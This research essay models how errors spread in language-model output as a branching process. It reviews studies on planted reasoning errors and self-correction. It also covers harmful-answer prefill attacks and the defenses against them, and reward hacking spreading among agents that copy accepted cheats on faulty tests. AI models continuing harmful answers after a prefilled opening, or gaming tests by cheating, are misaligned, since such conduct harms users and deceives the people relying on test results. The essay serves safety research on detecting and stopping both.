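The BBH figure for Gemma is probably too high. Two people checked 500 of its continuations, including 25 chosen at random from BBH. They found 6 wrong answers among the 25 (24%), while the automatic scoring had counted 11 (44%). In most of the misjudged cases, the scoring program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice. The order of the three problem sets stayed the same, with 15% wrong on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K.

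It is much less clear how often the models corrected the error rather than ignored it. A language model judge classified 27% of all Gemma's continuations as self-corrections, but the two people reclassified 86 of the 119 they checked as ignoring the error. Depending on how its instructions were worded, the judge classified between 4% and 89% of the continuations with right answers as ignoring the error. The propagation rates don't depend on this distinction.

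### How much difficulty explains

GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with altered numbers, so the kind of error could have produced the differences. Jia and Mu therefore also inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions and altered numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems. These are the results for Gemma:

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or sign | 3.9% | 64.5% |
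| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Altered numbers were 16 times as likely to lead to a wrong answer on the harder task as on the easier one. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, in which difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

Those shares understate the importance of error type, which changed the propagation rate by 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic. The regression treated multistep arithmetic as the hardest of four difficulty levels, but that level contained only altered numbers, so any effect of error type there was attributed to difficulty.

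The variation within MMLU is better evidence, as Jia and Mu acknowledge. All its subjects have the same format and the same kinds of planted error, yet the propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Lucky guesses could explain part of this variation. In abstract algebra, where the rate was 49.5%, Gemma got only 38% of the four-option questions right. Many of those right answers were probably guesses, which any disturbance might change.

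The DeepSeek model resisted errors better than its accuracy would suggest. On BBH it was much less accurate than Gemma, but errors spoiled its answers less than half as often. Jia and Mu think reinforcement learning gave it a habit of checking. But they inserted the errors in the solution that the model writes after its reasoning. If the reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the correct values from there.

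### What a propagation rate reveals about R

It is tempting to read 40.9% as a low R, since most errors did not reach the answer. Suppose that offspring are Poisson and that the answer is wrong if the planted error's line is still active when the model gives it. If the answer lies one generation after the error, the propagation rate p is the chance of having any offspring:

p = 1 − e^(−R), so R = −ln(1 − p)

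If p is 40.9%, R is 0.53. If p is instead the chance of take-off, meaning that the line survives indefinitely, the take-off equation gives an R of 1.29. The same measurement therefore fits processes well below and well above the threshold. Jia and Mu did not make this calculation. The table repeats it for their other Gemma results with altered numbers or false statements.

| Propagation rate | R if the answer is 1 generation away | R if it is 2 generations away | R if the line must survive indefinitely |
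|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (GSM8K) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1.02 |
| 22.3% (MMLU) | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| 40.9% (BBH) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 64.5% (multistep arithmetic) | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.61 |

With three generations, 40.9% already corresponds to an R of 1.06. The estimates of R also depend on the offspring distribution. If it is geometric instead of Poisson, the two R values for BBH are 0.69 and 1.69.

Varying the distance between the error and the answer could in principle show which column applies. If an answer is wrong only when the line survives, the propagation rate should fall with distance, because the line has more chances to die out. Jia and Mu found that the rate instead rose, from 19.7% with one or two steps remaining to 41.0% with nine or more.

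One likely reason is that an early error comes before the results the answer depends on, while a late one may come after the model has worked them out. The tasks also differed in solution length. Either way, the assumption that an answer is wrong exactly when the line survives is too simple for these data, so 0.53 and 1.29 illustrate the ambiguity and are not estimates of Gemma's R.

Even a late error can determine the final answer, depending on its position. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins*, a small Qwen model received its own correct working followed by a line with a wrong answer. It gave that wrong answer in 69% of cases.

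### A less optimistic experiment

Silver and colleagues tested seven models in a similar way and found much less recovery. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a second model introduced one error, and the first model continued. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, of which only QwQ and R1 were trained for reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
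|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Silver and colleagues emphasize that every model sometimes recovered, even without special training in reasoning. But on GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B gave a wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the smaller related model in Jia and Mu's experiment.

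Differences in the planted errors probably explain much of this gap. Silver and colleagues told the second model to make a change that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and in their examples it also updated the calculations that depended on the change. Nearly four in five of Jia and Mu's errors on GSM8K were altered arithmetic signs. These made only 2.6% of answers wrong, compared with 8.6% for altered numbers. A wrong sign may have little effect if the correct result is still next to it.

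The effect of difficulty also reversed. Gemma 2 27B kept 13% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K and 44% on the harder MATH-500. Perhaps the first 100 tokens of a long solution contain less of the essential calculation. Difficulty cannot be the dominant influence in general if its effect reverses when errors are planted in a different way.

QwQ's recovery also depended on the style of the text. When another model had written the opening, QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K was only 24.0%, because it often did not start its usual self-checking. R1 still scored 87.0%.

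### Noticing an error and repairing it

To correct an error, a model has to notice it and then repair it, so

chance of correction = (chance of noticing) × (chance of repair after noticing)

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that the main obstacle to self-correction is noticing the error. Models often corrected an error in a user's message but missed the identical error in their own output. This "blind spot", the shortfall in correcting their own errors compared with a user's, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that appending "Wait" reduced the average by 89.3%. The models were evidently able to correct their errors but rarely began to do so.

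*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) separated the two stages using models' own errors. Four open models solved mathematics problems and rated their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in Llama and fewer than 2% in the other models.

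Theron then cut the solutions after the first wrong step and changed the confidence rating to 10%, with an instruction to re-examine the work whenever the rating was below 50%. In another condition, the text included an explicit statement that the step seemed to contain an error. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer. The last column gives the success rate of complete attempts at the same pool of problems, calculated from Theron's counts.

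| Model | Text unchanged | Confidence set to 10%, with instruction | Error pointed out | Complete attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 32.5% | 35.2% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 9.4% | 13.3% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 60% |

Left alone, the models failed to recover from 79–97% of their own errors. These rates are far higher than most of Jia and Mu's, although Theron chose problems that each model solved only some of the time.

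Theron concludes that noticing errors is the bottleneck, but the table shows that repairing them is also a serious obstacle. Under the 10% rating, Llama reconsidered its work in 92% of continuations but reached the right answer in only 32.5%. Even pointing out the faulty step did not raise any model above 43%. Starting again would probably have worked better, though this comparison is rough because the cut solutions may come from the harder problems in the pool. All four models are small by current standards, and none was trained with the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models.

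### The cost of false alarms

Doubt can also spoil correct work. When Theron attached the 10% rating to correct steps, with the same instruction, Llama's rate of right answers fell from 76.2% to 53.4%. Those figures determine how reliable an outside monitor must be before its warnings help:

minimum share of warnings that are right = loss on correct steps/(gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

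This is 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 59%, for Llama, 81% for Mistral, 28% for Qwen and 21% for Phi-4. A monitor that checks every step also has many chances to interrupt correct work. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, it will have interrupted 23% of solutions after five correct steps.

In the branching model, checking lowers R but can raise the base rate ν, because a false alarm that ruins a correct step is a new root error. With ν = 0.1% and R = 0.8, the long-run error rate ν/(1 − R) is 0.5%. If more checking lowers R to 0.7 but raises ν to 0.15%, the error rate is still 0.5%.

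### Training models to recover

Training small models on mistakes followed by corrections worked poorly for Wu and colleagues. Accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. The models learned to recognize planted errors much better than their own.

Recognizing an error did not guarantee correcting it either. In multiplication, a Qwen model announced a mistake after 78% of the errors made by an ordinary version of itself but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the same wrong step. The models also rarely corrected errors of this kind in Sudoku, where moves are easy to check. Wu and colleagues had suspected that checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, but that difficulty would not explain the Sudoku result.

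In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a model on its own failures. They chose problems that a small reasoning model almost always solved and collected its rare wrong attempts. They cut off each attempt at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reach the right answer from there. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%.

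Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty raised average accuracy almost as much, to 44.0%. But the two trained models responded very differently to a bad start. The table shows their accuracy on 131 problems when they started from scratch and when they continued from the first 30% of one of their own wrong or correct attempts.

| Model | From scratch | After a wrong start | After a correct start |
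|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on failed attempts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

A variant that always cut the failed attempts in half lost only 3.3 points after a wrong start. These results fit the distinction between making fewer new errors and recovering from errors. Overall accuracy hardly distinguishes the two trained models, just as an error rate alone cannot separate ν from R. However, training on failures made the model gain less from a correct start and apparently made it more likely to abandon good work.

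Kim and colleagues used the model's own errors and reinforcement learning, whereas Wu and colleagues used artificial errors and had their models imitate written corrections. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

### Failed agents and unused evidence

Agents should have an advantage in noticing errors because they receive new information from web pages, files and tools as they work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined whether agents use this advantage. They had a language model trace the error behind each of 95 failed runs, nearly all from two multi-agent systems.

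The errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

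An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents responded to a problem in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong belief or other faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form. In a branching process, this is like correcting an offspring while its parent can still produce more.

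These figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and, in each, mainly the error that led to the failure. A successful correction would usually have kept a run out of the sample. In 11 runs, though, the language model placed the main error later than the decisive mistake that human reviewers had marked, mostly because the agents had repaired the earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check the language model's annotations.

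Returning to an earlier state would often not have helped. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was itself faulty, and the restored agents would have followed it again.

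## Whether a harmful answer, once begun, continues

An unsafe token can have offspring just as a wrong number can, but a model that has begun a harmful answer may still stop and refuse. This is called refusal recovery, and it corresponds to correcting a wrong number. Experimenters measure how often it happens by writing the first tokens of a harmful answer (a harmful opening) into the model's reply and letting the model continue.

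### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then ran harmful answers through this model and its base model and compared the next-token probabilities. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

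Forcing a reply to start with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Ordinary training gives a model little practice in refusing after it has started to comply. People who write example replies do not write ones that change course in this way. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates itself, and once the model has learned to refuse at the start, those replies almost never begin harmfully. Ross and Bagnell's racing program had a similar gap, because its training data hardly ever showed how to get back onto the road.

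Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers in this test without a harmful opening. It gave harmful answers in 42% of cases when its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when it began with the first 40. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) still treats this problem, called shallow alignment, as a common result of standard fine-tuning and tests a training method that reduces it.

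### Refusal by length of the opening

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to openings of up to 2,500 tokens and counted refusals in the next 50 tokens. After an opening of only 25 tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens and between 0% and 15% after still longer openings, depending on the set of requests.

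These rates count only explicit refusals, which a program finds by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A model that changes the subject or gives a uselessly vague answer counts as not refusing. Qi and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether the answer was harmful, so a low refusal rate in one study does not mean the same thing as a high rate of harmful answers in the other. All the models in both studies are more than a year old.

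### Training models to refuse midway

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to stop partway through harmful answers. They used 256 examples in which a refusal follows at most 100 tokens of a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary requests. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57% to 4.5% when the first 40 were.

The protection weakens beyond the lengths used in training. In the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens, but only 47% to 61% after 500. Just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions also undid most of the protection, reducing refusals at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

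*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models on their own unsafe reasoning instead of prepared openings. During reinforcement learning, a separate safety model reads each chain of thought and marks the point where it becomes unsafe. The program cuts the text there and stores it. Later, the model continues from the stored text and receives a reward if its final answer is safe. The store holds at most 256 pieces of text and discards the oldest first, so the examples reflect the model's recent mistakes.

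The table gives the share of safe answers to WildJailbreak, a set of requests that disguise harmful intent. The first two models, shortened here to R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B, are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

| Training | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.1% | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.5% | 87.8% | 82.8% |
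| Fixed harmful openings | 74.9% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| The model's own unsafe reasoning | 91.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Fixed openings, which all came from R1-Qwen-7B, did not help Qwen3-8B compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on each model's own failures helped all three models, although the gain over fixed openings was small for R1-Llama-8B. This agrees with the results on mathematics, where training on a model's own failed attempts worked better than training on artificial errors. Scores on mathematics tests hardly changed, and the trained models still answered at least 96% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

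### Does every token start its own line?

If each of the k tokens in the opening starts an independent line with extinction probability q, the branching model gives a q^k chance of a safe outcome. Doubling the length of the opening should therefore square that chance, which can be tested. If 80% of replies end safely after a 50-token opening, 64% should do so after a 100-token opening.

The published curves contain enough data for this test, though none of the papers includes it. In each row of the table, the safe rate at one opening length gives a value of q, which predicts the safe rate at a longer one. "Safe" means a refusal in the Gemma row and an answer judged not harmful in the others. In the last three rows, the opening is unsafe reasoning and the models were trained with the *Self-ReSET* method.

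| Model | Safe at the shorter length | Longer opening | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.9% (5 tokens) | 40 tokens | 1% | 43.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, recovery training | 97.2% (5 tokens) | 40 tokens | 80% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recovery training | about 90% (100 tokens) | 500 tokens | 59% | 47% to 61% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 74.8% (50 tokens) | 750 tokens | 1% | 44.3% |
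| R1-Llama-8B | 82.1% (50 tokens) | 750 tokens | 5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% (50 tokens) | 750 tokens | 14% | 84.9% |

The prediction is badly wrong in five of the six rows, always because length matters much less than predicted. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, even though the last three rows include only 106 to 131 pieces of reasoning per model, as inferred from the percentages. For Qwen3-8B, an opening 15 times as long has the same effect as only 1.2 times as many independent errors, and for R1-Qwen-7B the figure is 2.8.

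Gemma is the exception, and its agreement with the rule may be a coincidence. Its recovery training covered only the first 100 tokens of an answer, which is enough to explain why refusals become rarer at 500. The prediction is also imprecise because it raises a rate of "about 90%" to the fifth power. A rate of 88% would predict 53%, and 92% would predict 66%.

The obvious fix is to count the whole opening as one error, like the phrase "Sure, here is how", since a passage of harmful instructions has one topic and one purpose. Then k would be 1 for openings of every length and the safe rate would be constant, as it nearly is for Qwen3-8B.

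The rule can also fit the measurements if q differs between requests. Suppose Llama-2-7B-Chat always ends safely on 43% of the requests, and on the others each token of the opening has a q of 0.76. The average safe rate would then be 47% after 10 tokens and 43% after 20. The observed rates are 48.5% and 43.9%. The values 43% and 0.76 were chosen using the other two of the four measurements, so only these two are a test, but the agreement is good. An average over many requests therefore cannot rule out independent lines within each one.

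The published results give only averages, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations. An experimenter could do so by continuing the same 40-token opening a hundred times for each request. If the outcome depends mostly on the request, nearly all continuations of a given request will be safe or nearly all will be harmful. If the opening is a single error with the same chance of dying out for every request, about 43% of each request's continuations will be safe.

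### Harm that the model registers but does not act on

A model's internal activity can still reveal whether an answer is harmful after the model has stopped refusing. In chat models, a short marker opens the assistant's turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted this marker again in the middle of an answer and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activity at that point. The classifier separated harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. As harmful answers got longer, they became easier to identify at the inserted marker but harder to identify at the last ordinary token.

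They built two defenses on this result. The first, called rethinking, pauses every 100 tokens or so, copies the reply, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program ends the real reply with it. The second defense stops the reply as soon as the classifier detects harm.

After a 500-token opening, Gemma-2-9B by itself refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Rethinking raised this to between 79% and 94%, and the classifier raised it to at least 99.7%. On eight sets of harmless questions, the classifier wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of answers. Only rethinking could be used with Claude Sonnet 4, because the model's internal activity is not public. It raised refusals to at least 90% at every opening length up to 2,500 tokens.

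For mistakes in arithmetic, noticing the error seemed to be a large part of the difficulty. Here the information is present but has little effect on the text. However, a successful classifier is weak evidence that the model itself uses this information, because several hundred tokens of dangerous instructions are easy to recognize. Two separate safety models that read only the text caught between 91% and 99.6% of the same openings. Rethinking is better evidence because the model writes the refusal itself. The marker returns it to the start of a turn, where its safety training had the most effect.

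Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, measured how strongly a model's internal activity pointed toward words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and toward words for harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", over the course of the opening. Both signals weakened as the opening got longer. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level. When the researchers pushed the refusal signal back toward its strength before the opening, harmful answers became much rarer in four small open models, so the signal influences what the model writes.

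This result is hard to fit to a branching process, in which every error has one parent. If the whole opening gradually weakens the refusal signal, and the weakened signal makes the next harmful sentence likely, that sentence has no single parent among the earlier tokens. Recovery doesn't fit the model either, because independent lines of descent would die out one by one, but restoring the refusal signal ends all of them together. A text that switches between a compliant and a refusing state would behave the same way.

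### The first token of the reasoning

Many reasoning models are less safe than ordinary chat models from the same family. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, traced part of the difference to the first token of the reasoning. While the reasoning models processed a harmful request, their internal refusal signal was fairly close to that of the corresponding chat model, but it dropped sharply at this first token. The token was usually "Okay" or "Alright", even in replies that ended in a refusal.

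To test whether this position matters, they replaced the first tokens with a single word, such as "Safety", or with an eight-token sentence about thinking of safety first. They also trained an artificial token that corresponds to no word. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully and, where available, the percentage of harmless requests that they wrongly refused.

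| Start of the reasoning | R1-Qwen-7B, harmful answers | R1-Qwen-7B, wrong refusals | R1-Llama-8B, harmful answers | R1-Llama-8B, wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 49.2 | 13.2 | 37.4 | 5.2 |
| One safety-related word | 20.1 | not reported | 4.5 | not reported |
| Eight-token sentence | 24.6 | 38.0 | 10.5 | 22.4 |
| Trained token | 4.8 | 37.2 | 2.2 | 11.6 |

A single word at the start of the response cut harmful answers by more than half in R1-Qwen-7B and by almost nine-tenths in R1-Llama-8B. Eight tokens did slightly worse than one, so the number of safe tokens at the start matters little, as with harmful tokens. When the researchers instead trained a token for the beginning of the prompt, it did not help. A token's effect therefore depends heavily on its position, whereas a simple Galton–Watson process gives every error the same offspring distribution.

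The drop in the refusal signal cannot fully explain these models' harmful answers. Relative to the strength of the signals, the gap between the reasoning model and the chat model widened by 189% in R1-Llama-8B and by only 20% in R1-Qwen-7B, yet R1-Qwen-7B gave more harmful answers. The trained token was also much less effective against disguised requests, which both models still answered harmfully about a quarter of the time.

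### Steering the first few steps

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, intervene slightly later and only when necessary. Their method, SafeThink, uses a separate model to score every reasoning step for safety. If a step scores too low, SafeThink replaces it with the words "Wait, think safely" and the reasoning model tries again. They tested it on models that handle both images and text.

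When the program intervened in the reasoning, the share of harmful answers fell from 63% to 6% for LlamaV-o1 on one set of disguised requests and from 69% to 6% for R1-Onevision on another. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%. Most of the reduction in harmful answers remained when the program could intervene only in the first one to three steps, because reasoning that had moved away from the harmful request usually did not return to it.

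Early intervention is therefore sufficient, but the experiment does not show that it is necessary, because intervention was always allowed from the first step. The results with rethinking suggest that later intervention can also work, since models resumed refusing after harmful openings thousands of tokens long.

Resampling without the three inserted words failed. Ghosal and colleagues drew up to 20 candidates for the next step and chose the safest, but even that one typically scored below the safety threshold. If each candidate had a 5% chance of being safe, at least one of 20 would be safe 64% of the time, so the true chance was probably below 5%. With the inserted words, two candidates were enough. In branching terms, an unsafe line of reasoning had almost no chance of ending at the next step unless the words were inserted.

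The wording also mattered, since "Wait, think again" left the scores below the threshold. In mathematics, "Wait" alone had greatly reduced models' failure to correct their own errors, presumably because models can spot a wrong sum when they recheck it. But a harmful plan can contain no mistakes, so a model that checks only the plan's logic finds nothing to correct.

### From one reply to the next

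Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, found that a model that has complied with one harmful request often complies with others later in the conversation.

Bad behavior can also pass from one model's text to another's. AI agents that read each other's work form a population much like the ones mathematicians invented branching processes to describe, and a researcher can record who saw whose work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating in such groups. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade working around it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the test.

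Most experiments used agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared record listed each teammate's previous code and labeled it as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating spread in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

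Some of this cheating arose without contagion. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated because their instructions included a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Those cheats are root errors, and the sentence raised their base rate.

Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. In the earlier experiments on planted sentences, outside text also influenced models less than their own text did. If this pattern is general, experiments with handwritten cheats will underestimate R.

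Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which allows another test of independence. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% of agents cheated when they saw no cheats, 58% when they saw one and 68% when they saw three. If each visible cheat had the same independent chance of causing a new one, 89% of agents would have cheated after seeing three. For GPT-4.1, the same assumption gives 99.7%, and the observed rate was 94%. As with longer harmful openings, additional cheats add less than independent causes would. Here too, the averages may combine problems on which agents cheat easily with others on which they rarely do.

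### Stopping the spread

Many agents copied cheats that had been rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who later saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The rejected code remained in the record for agents to copy, and Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would end the spread.

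Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. In one experiment with an unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two. In another experiment, the cheating rate after a single warning was 20% if the cheat was unlabeled and 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

The tendency to cheat carried over to a new problem mainly when the agent kept its context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record, so replacing the context with notes removed most of the memory kernel.

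### Counting offspring among agents

Vaid's largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest, leaving 191 free to choose. On the first problem, in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks with warnings, it reached only 12%.

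Not all of the cheating spread from earlier cheats, so the rise from 11% to 30% does not establish an R above 1. It would imply growth by a factor of 1.4 per round only if every new cheat descended from cheats in the round before. The first cheats numbered 21 (11% of 191 agents), and the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so at least 15 must have had another source. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbor had, and ran a separate experiment to find out why. Seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%.

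If fresh cheats kept arising at 11% per round, the equation for a branching process with immigrants gives

0.11 × (1 + R + R² + R³) = 0.30

and R is about 0.75. The same rise therefore fits a process that would die out without fresh cheats and one that would grow on its own. Neither estimate comes from Vaid.

Comparing agents with and without cheating neighbors gives a higher figure. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time and the rest 2%, a difference of 42 percentage points. An agent had about 4.5 neighbors who were free to choose, so each cheat would have caused up to 1.9 others in the next round. This is too high, because many agents had several cheating neighbors and the calculation counts the same cheat once for each of them. It also treats the whole difference as causal, although agents close together in the network may have cheated for the same reason, such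 as having seen the same honest failures.

Networks without a planted cheater would provide the missing base rate, but every network in this experiment had one. Vaid plans to release the results for each agent. Researchers could then trace which cheats each agent had seen in each round and divide the credit for each new cheat among its possible parents, as epidemiologists do with cases of disease.

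Even a careful count of offspring would apply to only one arrangement of agents, because the number depends on how many agents read each cheat. In a team of 16 where all agents read the same record, an accepted cheat reaches 15 others and could have more than 13 offspring at the rates Vaid measured. With two readers, it could have at most two. The shape of the network appeared to have a smaller effect. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbors were also each other's neighbors, but the experiment was too small to establish this difference.

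The task mattered more than any of this. On the second problem Vaid used in these networks, the planted agent again cheated in every round, but the other agents did not cheat in any of their 3,055 submissions.

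## Explanations without branching

Errors can accumulate in a text without forming family trees. A few positions may carry most of the risk, or the model may slip into a bad state and later leave it. The text may pass a point after which it cannot recover, or one cause may produce many errors at once. These explanations have different formulas and predict different results for experiments with planted errors.

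### A few tokens that matter

*Beyond Exponential Decay* divides the n tokens of a text into two groups. The k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant parts of the text. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If the key tokens have an error rate of e_key and the others have a much lower rate of e_non, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

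If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, this is the constant-rate formula with a smaller error rate. The decline is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than n. The table shows how the growth of k affects the result, assuming 90 key tokens in the first 1,000, a 1% error rate at each, and no errors elsewhere.

| Growth in the number of key tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens | Correct at 100,000 tokens |
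|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None after the first 1,000 tokens | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The best evidence the paper cites is from Fang and co-workers, who found that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated almost perfectly with its performance on other tasks, while how well it predicted the rest had almost no correlation.

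But 9% is a share, so if it holds at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the first row applies. The paper proposes slower growth as a hypothesis. It synthesizes other people's results, reports no experiment of its own, and acknowledges that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Also, tokens that depend on distant context are not necessarily likely to be wrong.

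The last row requires more than the paper's assumption that the error rate of ordinary tokens approaches zero as the context grows. If the rate at token t were 0.1/t, it would approach zero, but the expected number of errors would still grow without limit.

The paper also cites majority voting, in which a program samples several answers to a question and takes the most common one. In one study, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. The paper argues that uniform errors would have produced several failures instead, but that doesn't follow. Errors at random positions lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer can still be the most common one even if it appears in only 40% of the samples.

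The key-token explanation is compatible with branching. According to the paper, most errors have no effect on later text, while a wrong key token makes the following tokens consistent with the error. In branching terms, most errors have no offspring and a few have many. An error's position, rather than chance, determines which kind it is in the paper's account.

### Falling into a bad state and leaving it

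Suppose a text is always either clean or contaminated. At each step, a clean text becomes contaminated with probability a, and a contaminated text recovers with probability r. The share of contaminated steps then settles at

a/(a + r)

With a = 0.01 and r = 0.04, the share of contaminated steps is 20%, and each contaminated stretch lasts 25 steps on average. As r falls, the share rises without a threshold, reaching 33% at r = 0.02 and 50% at r = 0.01.

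This model can be hard to tell from a branching process. The next step is contaminated with probability a if the current step is clean and 1 − r if the current step is contaminated, so contamination raises the probability by 1 − a − r, or 0.95 in the example. This is a Hawkes process with a base rate of 0.01 and a memory of one step. A researcher who counted every contaminated step as an error would find an R of 0.95 and a long-run error rate of 0.01/(1 − 0.95), again 20%. R cannot exceed 1 here because neither a nor r can be negative.

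The two models differ when a text contains several errors. In a branching process, each line of errors ends separately, whereas in the recovery chain another error has no effect on a text that is already contaminated, and one recovery clears all the errors. Harmful answers behaved more like the recovery chain, since longer openings reduced the chance of a safe outcome much less than they would if each line had to end independently.

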